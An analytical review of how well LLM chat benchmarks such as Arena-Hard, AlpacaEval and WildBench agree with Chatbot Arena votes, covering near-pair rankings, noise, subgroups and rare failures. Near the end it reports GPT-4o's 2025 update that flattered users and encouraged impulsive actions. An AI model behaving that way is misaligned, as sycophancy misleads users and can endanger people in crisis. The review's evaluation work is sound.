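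The scores that Liu, Liu and Cohan published allow a rough estimate of how much of Arena-Hard's agreement with the Arena remains when general capability is held fixed. Arena-Hard's rho with MixEval-Hard across the 23 models is about 0.71. With MixEval-Hard as the stand-in for capability, Arena-Hard's correlation with the Arena falls from 0.905 to about 0.80. With IFEval as the stand-in, it falls to about 0.64. IFEval keeps a similar amount of its own agreement with the Arena, between 0.6 and 0.7, when Arena-Hard is held fixed, so each test seems to measure something the other misses. These partial correlations probably overstate what remains beyond capability, because both stand-ins measure capability imperfectly and so remove only part of its effect.

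Experiments that start from the same model are a more direct check. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, its MT-Bench score rose but its MMLU score hardly changed, so MT-Bench scores must depend on something besides the knowledge that MMLU tests. But no human votes confirmed that people preferred the new answers. In *RSI Arena*, people voted on ten chatbots built from one base model, and WildBench and Arena-Hard ranked the chatbots much as the voters did. The ten may not have been equally capable, because training can damage a model's general abilities as well as improve its manner. Even so, this is the best evidence that the agreement between chat benchmarks and voters reflects more than how advanced a model is.

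Defenders can also object to subtracting capability, because someone who asks for help with a program is better served by a model that can program. General capability is part of answering well in a way that bold headings are not, which is a good reason not to dismiss the overall correlation. But it doesn't justify paying $20 to run Arena-Hard when IFEval needs no judge and ranks a wide range of models about as well. A chat benchmark has to justify its cost by the agreement that remains between models of equal capability. That agreement matters most to a developer choosing between versions of one model, because their general capability hardly differs.

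## Does the agreement hold between models of similar quality?

Developers mostly use chat benchmarks to compare models whose scores differ by no more than the gains that papers usually report. The models in validation studies are much further apart. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared WildBench with the Arena on 21 models, whose Arena scores ran from 990 for the small Gemma-2B to 1,285 for GPT-4o. On the Elo scale, that gap means GPT-4o would win about 85% of its comparisons with Gemma-2B, excluding ties, so almost any test could put those two in the right order.

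### Why a narrow range lowers the correlation

A correlation depends on how much the models differ as well as on how accurate the benchmark is. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose benchmark scores and Arena scores have a correlation of r across a wide set of models. In a narrower set, the benchmark scores have only a fraction u of their former standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the benchmark's errors stay the same size, the correlation in the narrower set is

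r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

With r at 0.95 and u at 0.2, the numerator is 0.19 and the denominator is √(0.0975 + 0.0361), or 0.366, so the correlation falls to 0.52.

| Correlation across all models | With half the spread | With a fifth | With a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The benchmark is just as accurate in the narrow set as in the wide one, but its errors are large compared with the differences between models in the narrow set. The Arena scores of the 21 models above have a standard deviation of about 83 points. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.95 would predict those scores with a typical error of about 26 points (83 × √(1 − 0.95²)). It would almost always order two models correctly if it predicted a gap of 100 points between them, but only about 61% of the time if it predicted a gap of 10 points.

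*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in real rankings. The study compared more than 40 benchmarks with one another, using either randomly chosen models or models that were neighbours in a ranking. Correlations were lower for neighbouring models, and the difference grew as the sets of models got smaller. The study also found that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

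### Chat benchmarks on near pairs

Small differences matter a great deal in research on preference optimization, which trains models on judgments of which answers are better. Xu and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of recent papers in this field report results only from AlpacaEval. To find out whether the gains in such papers are meaningful, they borrowed a method from research on automatic summarization. They calculated Kendall's tau between the benchmark and the Arena using only pairs of models whose benchmark scores differed by less than a chosen margin.

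The margin was roughly the average improvement that recent papers report, which is 2 points on most benchmarks and 0.5 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Margin for near pairs | Tau, near pairs | Near pairs in Arena order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 | 60% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 | 60% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 | 67% |
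| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 | 54% |

(The last column follows from tau if there are no ties.)

Length-controlled AlpacaEval ordered 93% of all pairs the same way as the Arena, but only 60% of near pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Agreement improved with wider margins. For pairs less than 10 points apart, AlpacaEval's tau was 0.730, though Arena-Hard's was still only 0.470. These wider sets include the near pairs, so agreement must be higher than these figures for pairs that are actually 5 or 10 points apart.

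The overall correlation can also mislead someone choosing between two versions of a benchmark. Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its overall tau from 0.815 to 0.869 but lowered its tau on near pairs from 0.319 to 0.196. MixEval-Hard also had a higher overall tau than MixEval but a much lower one on near pairs. Both reversals could be due to chance, because there are few near pairs. Tau varies widely at even smaller margins, falling to −1 for MixEval-Hard at 0.3 points.

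WildBench seems to do better. It compares each model with three reference models of different strengths (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat) and averages the results. On near pairs, the average had a tau of 0.455, compared with −0.333, 0 and −0.429 with each reference model alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging helps overcome the weaknesses of single reference models.

That conclusion rests on very little data. The scores published with the paper include only 11 pairs within 2 points of each other, and WildBench ranked 8 of them in the same order as the Arena. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine. The paper's main table has no near-pair figure for WildBench because it excludes results based on fewer than 15 pairs. The figures for the separate reference models come from only six to nine pairs each. Averaging over three reference models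 also takes three times as many judgments, which would reduce random error by itself. When Xu and colleagues mixed reference models on AlpacaEval without adding judgments, they found no consistent improvement.

### Are near pairs simply ties?

A defender can reply that two models within 2 points of each other may be equally good, in which case their order on the Arena is partly luck and no benchmark should be expected to reproduce it. Perlitz and colleagues make the related point that unreliable scores put an upper limit, which researchers call a noise ceiling, on how far two benchmarks can agree.

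Some of the noise comes from the benchmark. AlpacaEval calculates each win rate from 805 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the difference between two models' win rates has a standard error of up to 2.5 points. If the noise were that large and were the only source of disagreement, about 65% of pairs within 2 points would be in the right order, for a tau of about 0.30. With half as much noise, tau would be about 0.53. AlpacaEval's actual tau of 0.196 is below both, but noise could account for much of the fall from 0.869.

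Arena scores contain noise too. The usual formula for its effect, known as attenuation, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark × reliability of Arena),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. Suppose each Arena score has a standard error of 6 points, as it would after about 3,000 votes. Among models with a standard deviation of 83 points, noise makes up only about 0.5% of the variation. Among models with a standard deviation of 17 points, it makes up about 12%, and even a perfect benchmark could only reach a correlation of 0.94. If the benchmark's own reliability were 0.80, the limit would be 0.84. At a standard deviation of 8 points, noise in the votes alone would lower the limit to 0.66.

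Noisy votes can therefore explain a disagreement only when two models are nearly tied on the Arena, and near pairs on a benchmark are often further apart than that. WildBench's 11 near pairs were between 8 and 52 points apart on the Arena, with a median of 21. With standard errors of 6 points, a gap of about 17 is enough to separate two models, and 7 of the 11 pairs had a larger gap. For example, WildBench scored Starling-LM-7B-beta slightly above Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was 33 points ahead on the Arena.

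In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) drew small sets of questions from exam-style tests and checked how often each set ranked two models in the same order as the full test. The small set and the full test measure the same ability, and neither uses judges or voters, so any disagreement comes from the choice of questions. When two models were 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of selecting 10 questions ordered them correctly more than 65% of the time, while 500 randomly chosen questions did so over 90% of the time. A chat benchmark of 500 prompts might therefore be large enough to order such models, although verdicts on open-ended answers are probably noisier than marks on multiple-choice questions.

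*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* provides the best evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. In its experiment, an LLM judge compared every pair of 22 recent models directly, on 50 to 750 Arena-Hard prompts. If the choice of prompts were the main source of error, using more of them should have brought the judge's ranking closer to the voters'. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average correlation hardly changed, and tau was 0.495 with all 750 prompts. The judge and the voters must have disagreed systematically. They may have had different preferences, or the models may really rank differently on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts than on the requests that Arena visitors usually make.

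Defenders of the benchmark can fairly put most of the blame on papers that treat a 2-point gain as progress, because Arena-Hard reports confidence intervals, and by those intervals a gap that small is usually inconclusive. But this also means that many of the gains developers care about are too small for the benchmark to confirm.

The results from *RSI Arena* are more encouraging, because both WildBench and Arena-Hard ranked ten chatbots much as voters did. But chatbots that share a base model aren't necessarily similar in quality.

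### The reference model

When a benchmark compares every model with one reference model, two models of similar quality are harder to rank if the reference is much stronger or weaker than both. For example, if two models are 20 Arena points apart and the reference is midway between them, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them win rates of 51.4% and 48.6% against the reference, a difference of almost 3 percentage points. If the reference is 400 Arena points above the midpoint, the win rates are 9.6% and 8.6%, a difference of 1 percentage point.

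Xu and colleagues looked for this problem in the 55,000 released human votes from Arena, which cover 64 models. For each of the ten most common models, they kept only the votes that involved it and ranked the other models by their win rates against it. Tau between this ranking and the official Arena ranking was 0.58 when the reference was Claude Instant 1 and 0.40 when it was GPT-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval's usual reference model. A single reference model can therefore give a poor ranking even without an LLM judge.

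Much of that loss could be due to too few votes. The ten reference models appeared in an average of about 4,900 votes each, or 78 for each possible opponent, and a win rate from 78 votes has a standard error of nearly 6 points. But GPT-4-1106-preview had the most votes of the ten and still gave the worst overall ranking, so the choice of reference seems to matter as well. It was one of the strongest models in the data, and of the ten references it gave the best ranking of the other strong models.

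A better reference model would not be enough to fix the low agreement on pairs of models of similar quality. Xu and colleagues tried 20 reference models on AlpacaEval, grouped into four tiers by Arena score. In every tier, the average tau was between 0.71 and 0.75 across all pairs of test models, but between −0.01 and 0.14 on pairs within 2 points of each other.

*Mediocrity is the key* points to the same conclusion for recent models. With DeepSeek-V3 judging, rankings based on a single reference model had an average tau of 0.480 with the Arena, compared with 0.495 when the judge compared all pairs. Using one reference therefore lowered tau only slightly on average, though a bad choice such as o3 lowered it much more. The average single-reference ranking also had a tau of 0.901 with the judge's own all-pairs ranking, so most of the disagreement with voters must come from the judge or the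 prompts. The choice of judge clearly mattered, since tau for the all-pairs rankings ranged from 0.333 with the small Qwen3 8B to 0.514 with GPT-OSS 120B.

A poor reference model also wastes prompts. A prompt helps to rank two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference, which happened on 61% of prompts with o3 Mini as the reference and 45% with o3. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of these useful prompts. The team calculates that a benchmark needs 617 useful prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this advantage. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini or 1,400 with o3, but the second version of Arena-Hard has only 750.

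For developers who only want to know whether a new version beats the old one, the team recommends comparing the two directly. This avoids wasting prompts on a third model, though the judge may still disagree with users about which version is better.

### Correlations from a few models

The correlations themselves are uncertain, because most validation studies compare few models. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r into

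z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

With n models, the Fisher-transformed correlation z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). *Auto-Arena*'s correlation of 0.917 on nine models gives a z of 1.57 with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval is therefore 0.77 to 2.37 for z, or 0.65 to 0.98 for the correlation. The calculation is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows how imprecise a correlation based on so few models can be.

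| Models compared | Approximate 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

In its main comparison, WildBench reports a correlation with Arena scores of 0.984 across the six top models, compared with 0.909 for Arena-Hard. The 95% confidence interval is 0.86 to nearly 1 for WildBench and 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard. Because both correlations use the same six Arena scores, a proper test would examine the difference between them directly, but six models are too few to settle which benchmark is better.

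These intervals may be too narrow, because the formula only accounts for chance in the choice of models. For the correlation of 0.92 in *RehearsalBench*, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.73, while bootstrapping gives 0.50. Leaving out one of the study's four data sources lowered the correlation itself to 0.73. *Benchmark^2* (2026) also used bootstrapping and found that intervals for the agreement between benchmarks were typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide.

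Researchers rarely choose their models at random, and different choices can give very different results. Perlitz and colleagues found that tau between the Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models. With very small sets of models, the standard deviation of tau across choices approached 0.25. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range.

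*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites this advice and uses 15 models. It gives the standard error of a rank correlation with that many models as about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. That is precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none, but not to choose between two benchmarks with correlations of 0.90 and 0.95.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, calculated from only five models. The paper attributes such inflated values to the particular models in the sample and warns against treating them as evidence that the benchmarks are meaningfully related.

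### Statistics that reverse the verdict

Benchmark makers also have to choose a statistic. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two benchmarks with the Arena, and which one looks better depends on the statistic used. The two benchmarks are MMLU and the paper's own score, which combines short tests of factual recall, social sensitivity and problem solving.

| Benchmark | Correlation of scores with the Arena | Correlation of ranks with the Arena |
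|---|---|---|
| Project MPG | 0.916 | 0.687 |
| MMLU | 0.772 | 0.846 |

Spangher and colleagues emphasise the first column and suggest that their benchmark, Project MPG, may give a better estimate of a new model's Arena ranking. However, MMLU did better on ranks. The published p-values suggest that the rank correlations come from 13 models for Project MPG and 12 for MMLU. Their approximate 95% intervals are 0.22 to 0.90 and 0.53 to 0.96, so neither benchmark is clearly better.

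The two statistics can disagree this much because one very weak model can dominate a correlation of scores. Suppose five models have these scores:

| Model | Arena score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 80 |
| B | 1,290 | 82 |
| C | 1,280 | 84 |
| D | 1,270 | 86 |
| E | 1,100 | 40 |

The benchmark reverses the human ranking of the four good models, but the Pearson correlation is 0.97 because both the benchmark and the human ratings put model E far behind the rest. Spearman's rho is 0. A developer choosing among the top four would do better to ignore the benchmark.

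Lin and colleagues' comparison of 14 models shows a milder reversal. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a higher Pearson correlation with the Arena than Arena-Hard did (0.951 against 0.925) but a lower Spearman's rho (0.924 against 0.965). Someone predicting a model's Arena score needs the Pearson correlation, while someone choosing the best model needs Spearman's rho, which compares rank order. Neither statistic gives special weight to pairs of models of similar quality.

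Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations were typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same benchmarks. Some researchers use one threshold, such as 0.8, for both, so the same pair of benchmarks could count as agreeing under Pearson but not under Kendall's tau.

The choice of criterion makes a comparable difference. On 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.82 with the Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both are supposed to measure how well models chat. To make results more stable, Perlitz and colleagues suggest using the average of several suitable benchmarks as the criterion, and comparing a benchmark's correlation with those of other benchmarks. Their software package BenchBench applies these recommendations. Combined with a larger, random set of models, the recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

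A more stable correlation isn't necessarily more useful to a developer. Averaging many benchmarks may make the criterion reflect general capability more and voters' preferences less, and choosing models from the full range of quality brings back the pairs that are easy to rank. Perlitz and colleagues partly address the second problem by asking for separate results on groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. The groups of five come closest to a developer's choice between similar models. A correlation from any one of these groups would be very uncertain, so researchers need to average over many of them.

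## What an overall ranking hides about groups of users and rare failures

Even a benchmark that ordered every pair of closely ranked models the same way as the Arena would predict only an average. The Arena ranking combines votes from people who want different things, and a vote against a dangerous answer counts no more than a vote against a dull one. A developer therefore can't tell from a perfect correlation whether some users would be better off with another model, or how often the model fails badly.

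### How a majority outvotes a minority

Suppose 80% of voters choose model X over model Y in 60% of comparisons, while the other 20% choose X in 30%. X then wins 54% of all comparisons (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) and ranks first.

| Voters | Share of votes | X's win rate | X's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 60% | 70 |
| Minority | 20% | 30% | −147 |
| Everyone | 100% | 54% | 28 |

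A benchmark that also ranks X first agrees perfectly with the Arena but misleads a fifth of the voters, whose preference for Y is stronger than the majority's preference for X. The Arena's ranking also depends on who votes. If the minority grew to more than a third of voters, Y would rank first without anyone changing their mind.

The Bradley-Terry model treats this kind of disagreement between users as noise. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that if each user makes only one comparison, nobody can work out from the votes which model benefits users most on average.

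Suppose X's strength exceeds Y's by 0.5 for 80% of users, while Y's exceeds X's by 3 for the other 20%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses X 62% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so X wins 51% of the votes. But the average difference in strength is 0.2 in Y's favour (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3). The vote totals would be about the same if X's strength exceeded Y's by 0.03 for every user. Telling these cases apart requires several comparisons from the same person.

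*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking method that protects large minorities. It limits the share of users who can prefer some lower-ranked model to everything in the top k places, and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A large group that wanted a different kind of chatbot would then see one near the top, even if most users disliked it. The method needs roughly k comparisons from each user, but by January 2024 Arena visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average.

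### Differences between tasks

Arena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of prompt, such as mathematics. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) finds that the order of models in Arena's data differs substantially between categories.

A model's lead can also vary greatly by topic. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 Arena prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending films. With 30 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to 9 points, so only the large differences are reliable. But someone who mainly wanted film recommendations would have gained little from choosing the higher-ranked model.

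In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict every chatbot's Bradley-Terry strength on a given prompt. The trained model predicts that o1-mini is much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

The team tested the method on 41,507 votes held out from training. The overall ranking predicted these votes slightly better than guessing, and the prompt-specific rankings beat the overall ranking by a margin several times as large. On the Arena, which often pairs models of similar strength, knowing what someone asked apparently helps predict their vote more than knowing how the two models rank overall.

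Frick and colleagues also built a router, a program that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models it expects to do best. They entered four versions on the Arena in January 2025, and all four beat the best single model. The top version scored 1,389 and the best single model 1,364, a 25-point lead that means winning about 54% of comparisons. That lead is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of four versions, each with only about 2,000 votes. The gap grew to 51 points when the team compared routers and single models in their weakest categories.

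Publishing a ranking for every task would be slow. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, and Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. The site would therefore have to collect around a million votes in total. Until then, a company that wants a chatbot for database work has to rely on a ranking based almost entirely on other kinds of requests.

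These results are compatible with the high correlations Yin and colleagues found between the Arena and rankings in nine separate areas. Even if strong models beat weak ones at almost everything, which strong model is best can still depend on the task.

### Differences between people

People may also disagree about the same kind of request. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants began each conversation by rating answers from up to four models on a sliding scale. The team encouraged them to discuss their values or controversial subjects, where it expected the most disagreement.

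The rankings changed with the participants and the topic. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B was seven places lower among participants from Asia, Mistral-7B was seven places higher among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts may be due to chance. The regional comparison used 1,246 people in all, and Kirk and colleagues found that a sample of 100 was too small to give a stable order among the top ten models. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the results may not apply to longer replies.

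They then simulated letting different groups choose a model. In each round, they drew a sample of participants, picked the model that the sample rated highest, and checked how well it would suit the US population. Models chosen by samples of 100 white participants tended to please the whole population more than models chosen by representative samples of 100, but they left non-white people worse off. The average can therefore rise while a minority loses out, and a benchmark validated only against the average would show the change as an improvement.

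The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three other randomly chosen models. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants who saw this model still preferred another one more often than not.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a larger study, HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and 28 models. Participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then said which model was better overall and on each of four qualities. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid study participants and so has an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

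One study estimated each model's general strength, then adjusted for voters' age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first in the older groups in both countries.

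These differences would barely lower the usual measure of agreement. If all 28 models moved by 2.8 places, the age group's ranking would still have a Spearman's rho of 0.94 with the overall ranking. If some models moved much further than others, as seems likely, rho would be around 0.91. Benchmark makers report correlations of that size as evidence of strong agreement with "human preference", but here young and old people could still favour different models.

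Chance probably explains part of the movement in HUMAINE too. Each of its 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. On their own, that many comparisons would give a model's score a standard error of 25 to 30 points on the Elo scale. The statistical method reduces this noise by pulling each group's estimates towards the overall ones, but many of the lower-ranked models had such close scores that a small error could move them several places.

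Noise is a much bigger problem in rankings for individual users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 users. The average correlation (rho) between a user's ranking and the overall one is only 0.043, which the paper presents as evidence that the overall ranking fails most people, but random rankings would also average close to zero. The correlations have a standard deviation of 0.283, about what we would expect if each user had ranked 13 or 14 models at random. With Elo ratings instead, about 30% of users have correlations of 0.50 or more. If the choice of formula matters this much, most users probably haven't voted often enough to reveal a stable ranking of their own.

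### Differences between languages

Models learn far more from some languages than from others, so their ranking could easily differ between English and Arabic speakers. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such differences in about 89,000 decisive Arena votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted a separate ranking to every language, language family and task with at least 50 votes.

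Within individual language families, the top five models overall ranked an average of 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. Grok-4, one of the five, came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

The true differences are probably smaller. Fifty votes on 52 models amount to about two comparisons per model. If a model wins both, its fitted Bradley-Terry strength has no upper limit, because a higher strength always makes those wins more probable. Moondra and colleagues found that scores were about a hundred times more spread out within language groups than overall, and they take this to mean that people who share a language agree with one another. Very small samples would produce wide spreads even without such agreement. In one of the smaller groups, Italian votes on creative writing, voters compared the models within each of two pairs but never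 across the pairs. The method still ranked all four models in a single order.

Moondra and colleagues also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, which makes any ranking look better than it would on new votes. Randomly chosen groups of votes had a smaller spread than language groups. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, this suggests that language has some real effect.

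They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. This would happen if every pair of models split the votes 64% to 36%. The opposing votes need not come from rival groups of users, because one person can prefer model X's recipe and model Y's poem.

One proposed alternative to a single leaderboard is to publish a handful of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%. This comparison favours the five, because a vote counts as covered if any one of them covers it. For example, a ranking with wide gaps between the models, paired with its exact reverse, would cover every vote without helping anyone choose a model.

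The first version of Arena-Hard can't detect this effect, whatever its size. Li and colleagues removed all non-English prompts and all conversations of more than one turn before selecting the 500 prompts. Their filter for demanding prompts then removed most requests such as help with flirty text messages. They acknowledge these gaps and attribute them to a shortage of longer conversations in the data and to the languages they speak. Their main validation used only English votes, so the reported correlation of 0.932 isn't evidence about Arena users who write in other languages. By January 2025, those users sent more than 40% of Arena's prompts.

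### Failures too rare to affect the score

Groups of users at least contribute enough votes to influence the ranking, but rare failures may not change it at all. Suppose a chatbot wins half its comparisons but gives a dangerously wrong answer to one prompt in 1,000, which would be a thousand dangerous answers a day if it answered a million requests daily. If voters notice every time, it loses those comparisons, half of which it would otherwise have won, so its win rate falls by 0.05 percentage points (0.5 × 0.001). That is about 0.35 Arena points, while a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. Arena would need about four million votes for this model before the drop was twice the standard error.

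A chat benchmark of 500 randomly chosen prompts will probably miss a failure that occurs on one prompt in 1,000, because the chance that none of its prompts trigger the failure is 0.999^500, or 61%. Even if a model fails on none of n prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

| Number of prompts | Chance of missing a failure that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
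|---|---|---|
| 80 (MT-Bench) | 92% | 3.7% |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 61% | 0.6% |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 45% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, but Arena-Hard's are not. If a model fails mainly in conversations with people in distress, the benchmark could miss the problem however many technical prompts it included. Even if one of its 500 prompts triggered the failure, a model that normally wins half its comparisons would lose only about 0.1 percentage points from its score.

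Failures don't have to be this rare to leave a ranking unchanged, because an Arena vote records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose model X beats model Y on 52% of ordinary prompts but gives dangerous answers to 1% of prompts and loses all of those comparisons. X still wins 51.5% overall (0.99 × 0.52) and ranks first. It would keep its lead until it gave dangerous answers to almost 4% of prompts. Arena-Hard reduces this problem a little by counting large losses more heavily. But its scale ends at "much worse", which could describe a useless answer as well as a dangerous one.

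### Failures that users don't notice or even like

The examples so far assume that voters recognise a bad answer. LMSYS tested this assumption by asking graduate students to fact-check answers from 160 Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students could use a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Win rate, Arena users | Win rate, two fact-checkers | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
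|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% | 79.4% |

Both fact-checkers preferred the stronger model more often than the users did. LMSYS attributes most of the extra disagreement between users and fact-checkers to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. In the battles with Llama, the win rate the LLM judge gave GPT-4-Turbo was also closer to the users' than to either fact-checker's. A benchmark with this judge could therefore agree well with the Arena partly because the judge and the voters miss some of the same errors. Missed errors didn't change the ranking here, because GPT-4-Turbo won easily by every count, but they could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

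Petrova and colleagues cite two 2024 studies with similar findings. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, found that people's ratings give too little weight to factual errors and are biased by how assertive an answer sounds. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, found that people favour answers that support their own position and are less sensitive to errors, while advanced language models give more weight to correctness and harmlessness. If so, an LLM judge could disagree with voters because it had detected a mistake they missed, and this would lower the benchmark's correlation with the Arena.

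Voters also seem to find safety hard to judge in ordinary conversation. In HUMAINE, participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that free conversation rarely brings out the differences. Still, Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it conversed but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

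A preference score can penalize caution. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave lower ratings to answers in which a model refused to engage. Refusals are often unnecessary, so those lower ratings may have been fair, but users would also give lower ratings to a model that correctly refused a harmful request.

Favourable user tests can be misleading, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. On 25 April the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured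 flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

In most conversations, flattery does little harm and may be welcome. But OpenAI was concerned that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The live comparisons involved ChatGPT users rather than Arena voters, but they shared an Arena score's weakness of measuring only what people preferred on average. A chat benchmark that predicted those preferences perfectly would have supported releasing the update.

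### When an average is enough

The people who build these rankings can fairly answer that they never claimed to cover every group of users or rare failures. LMSYS expected its users to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, and acknowledged in 2024 that its study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. *compar:IA* (2026), from the team behind a similar voting site run by the French government, describes the site's leaderboard positions as indicative rather than definitive, because they depend on who visits the site and what they ask. On this view, the fault lies with people who treat an average as a guarantee for every user.

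When a group of users has cast few votes, the average over all users can also predict the group's preferences better than its own votes do. Suppose the true gap between two models in a group typically differs from the overall gap by 20 points, but the estimate from the group's votes has a standard error of 40 points. The overall gap will then usually be closer to the group's true gap than that estimate is. Combining the two, as HUMAINE does, gives a more accurate estimate than either alone.

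A large overall lead limits how many people can disagree with it. If model X wins a share p of its comparisons with model Y, then voters who don't prefer X can make up at most 2(1 − p) of all voters, assuming that everyone compares the two models equally often. This limit is 92% for a win rate of 54%, and 20% for a win rate of 90%. The actual share will normally be smaller, because the limit is reached only if everyone else chooses X every time. The overall ranking is therefore fairly safe for choosing between a very strong model and a very weak one, whoever the users are. Between models of similar quality, it is a good guide only for users whose tastes and requests resemble those of Arena voters.

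A model can have rare, severe failures however large its lead in the overall ranking, so the average is enough only when a bad answer would do little harm. A company whose chatbot writes birthday greetings could reasonably choose the model that most people prefer. A company whose chatbot answers questions about medicines also needs to test directly how often the model recommends a dangerous dose.

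## Does the agreement survive training for the score?

The correlations in earlier sections come mostly from models whose developers weren't trying to raise their scores on the benchmark being validated. Developers couldn't have trained the 20 models in the Arena-Hard comparison for that benchmark, because LMSYS published it only after all of them were on the Arena. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers train models to do well on it, and its scores may then stop agreeing with human rankings. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

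### A search evaluator with two jobs

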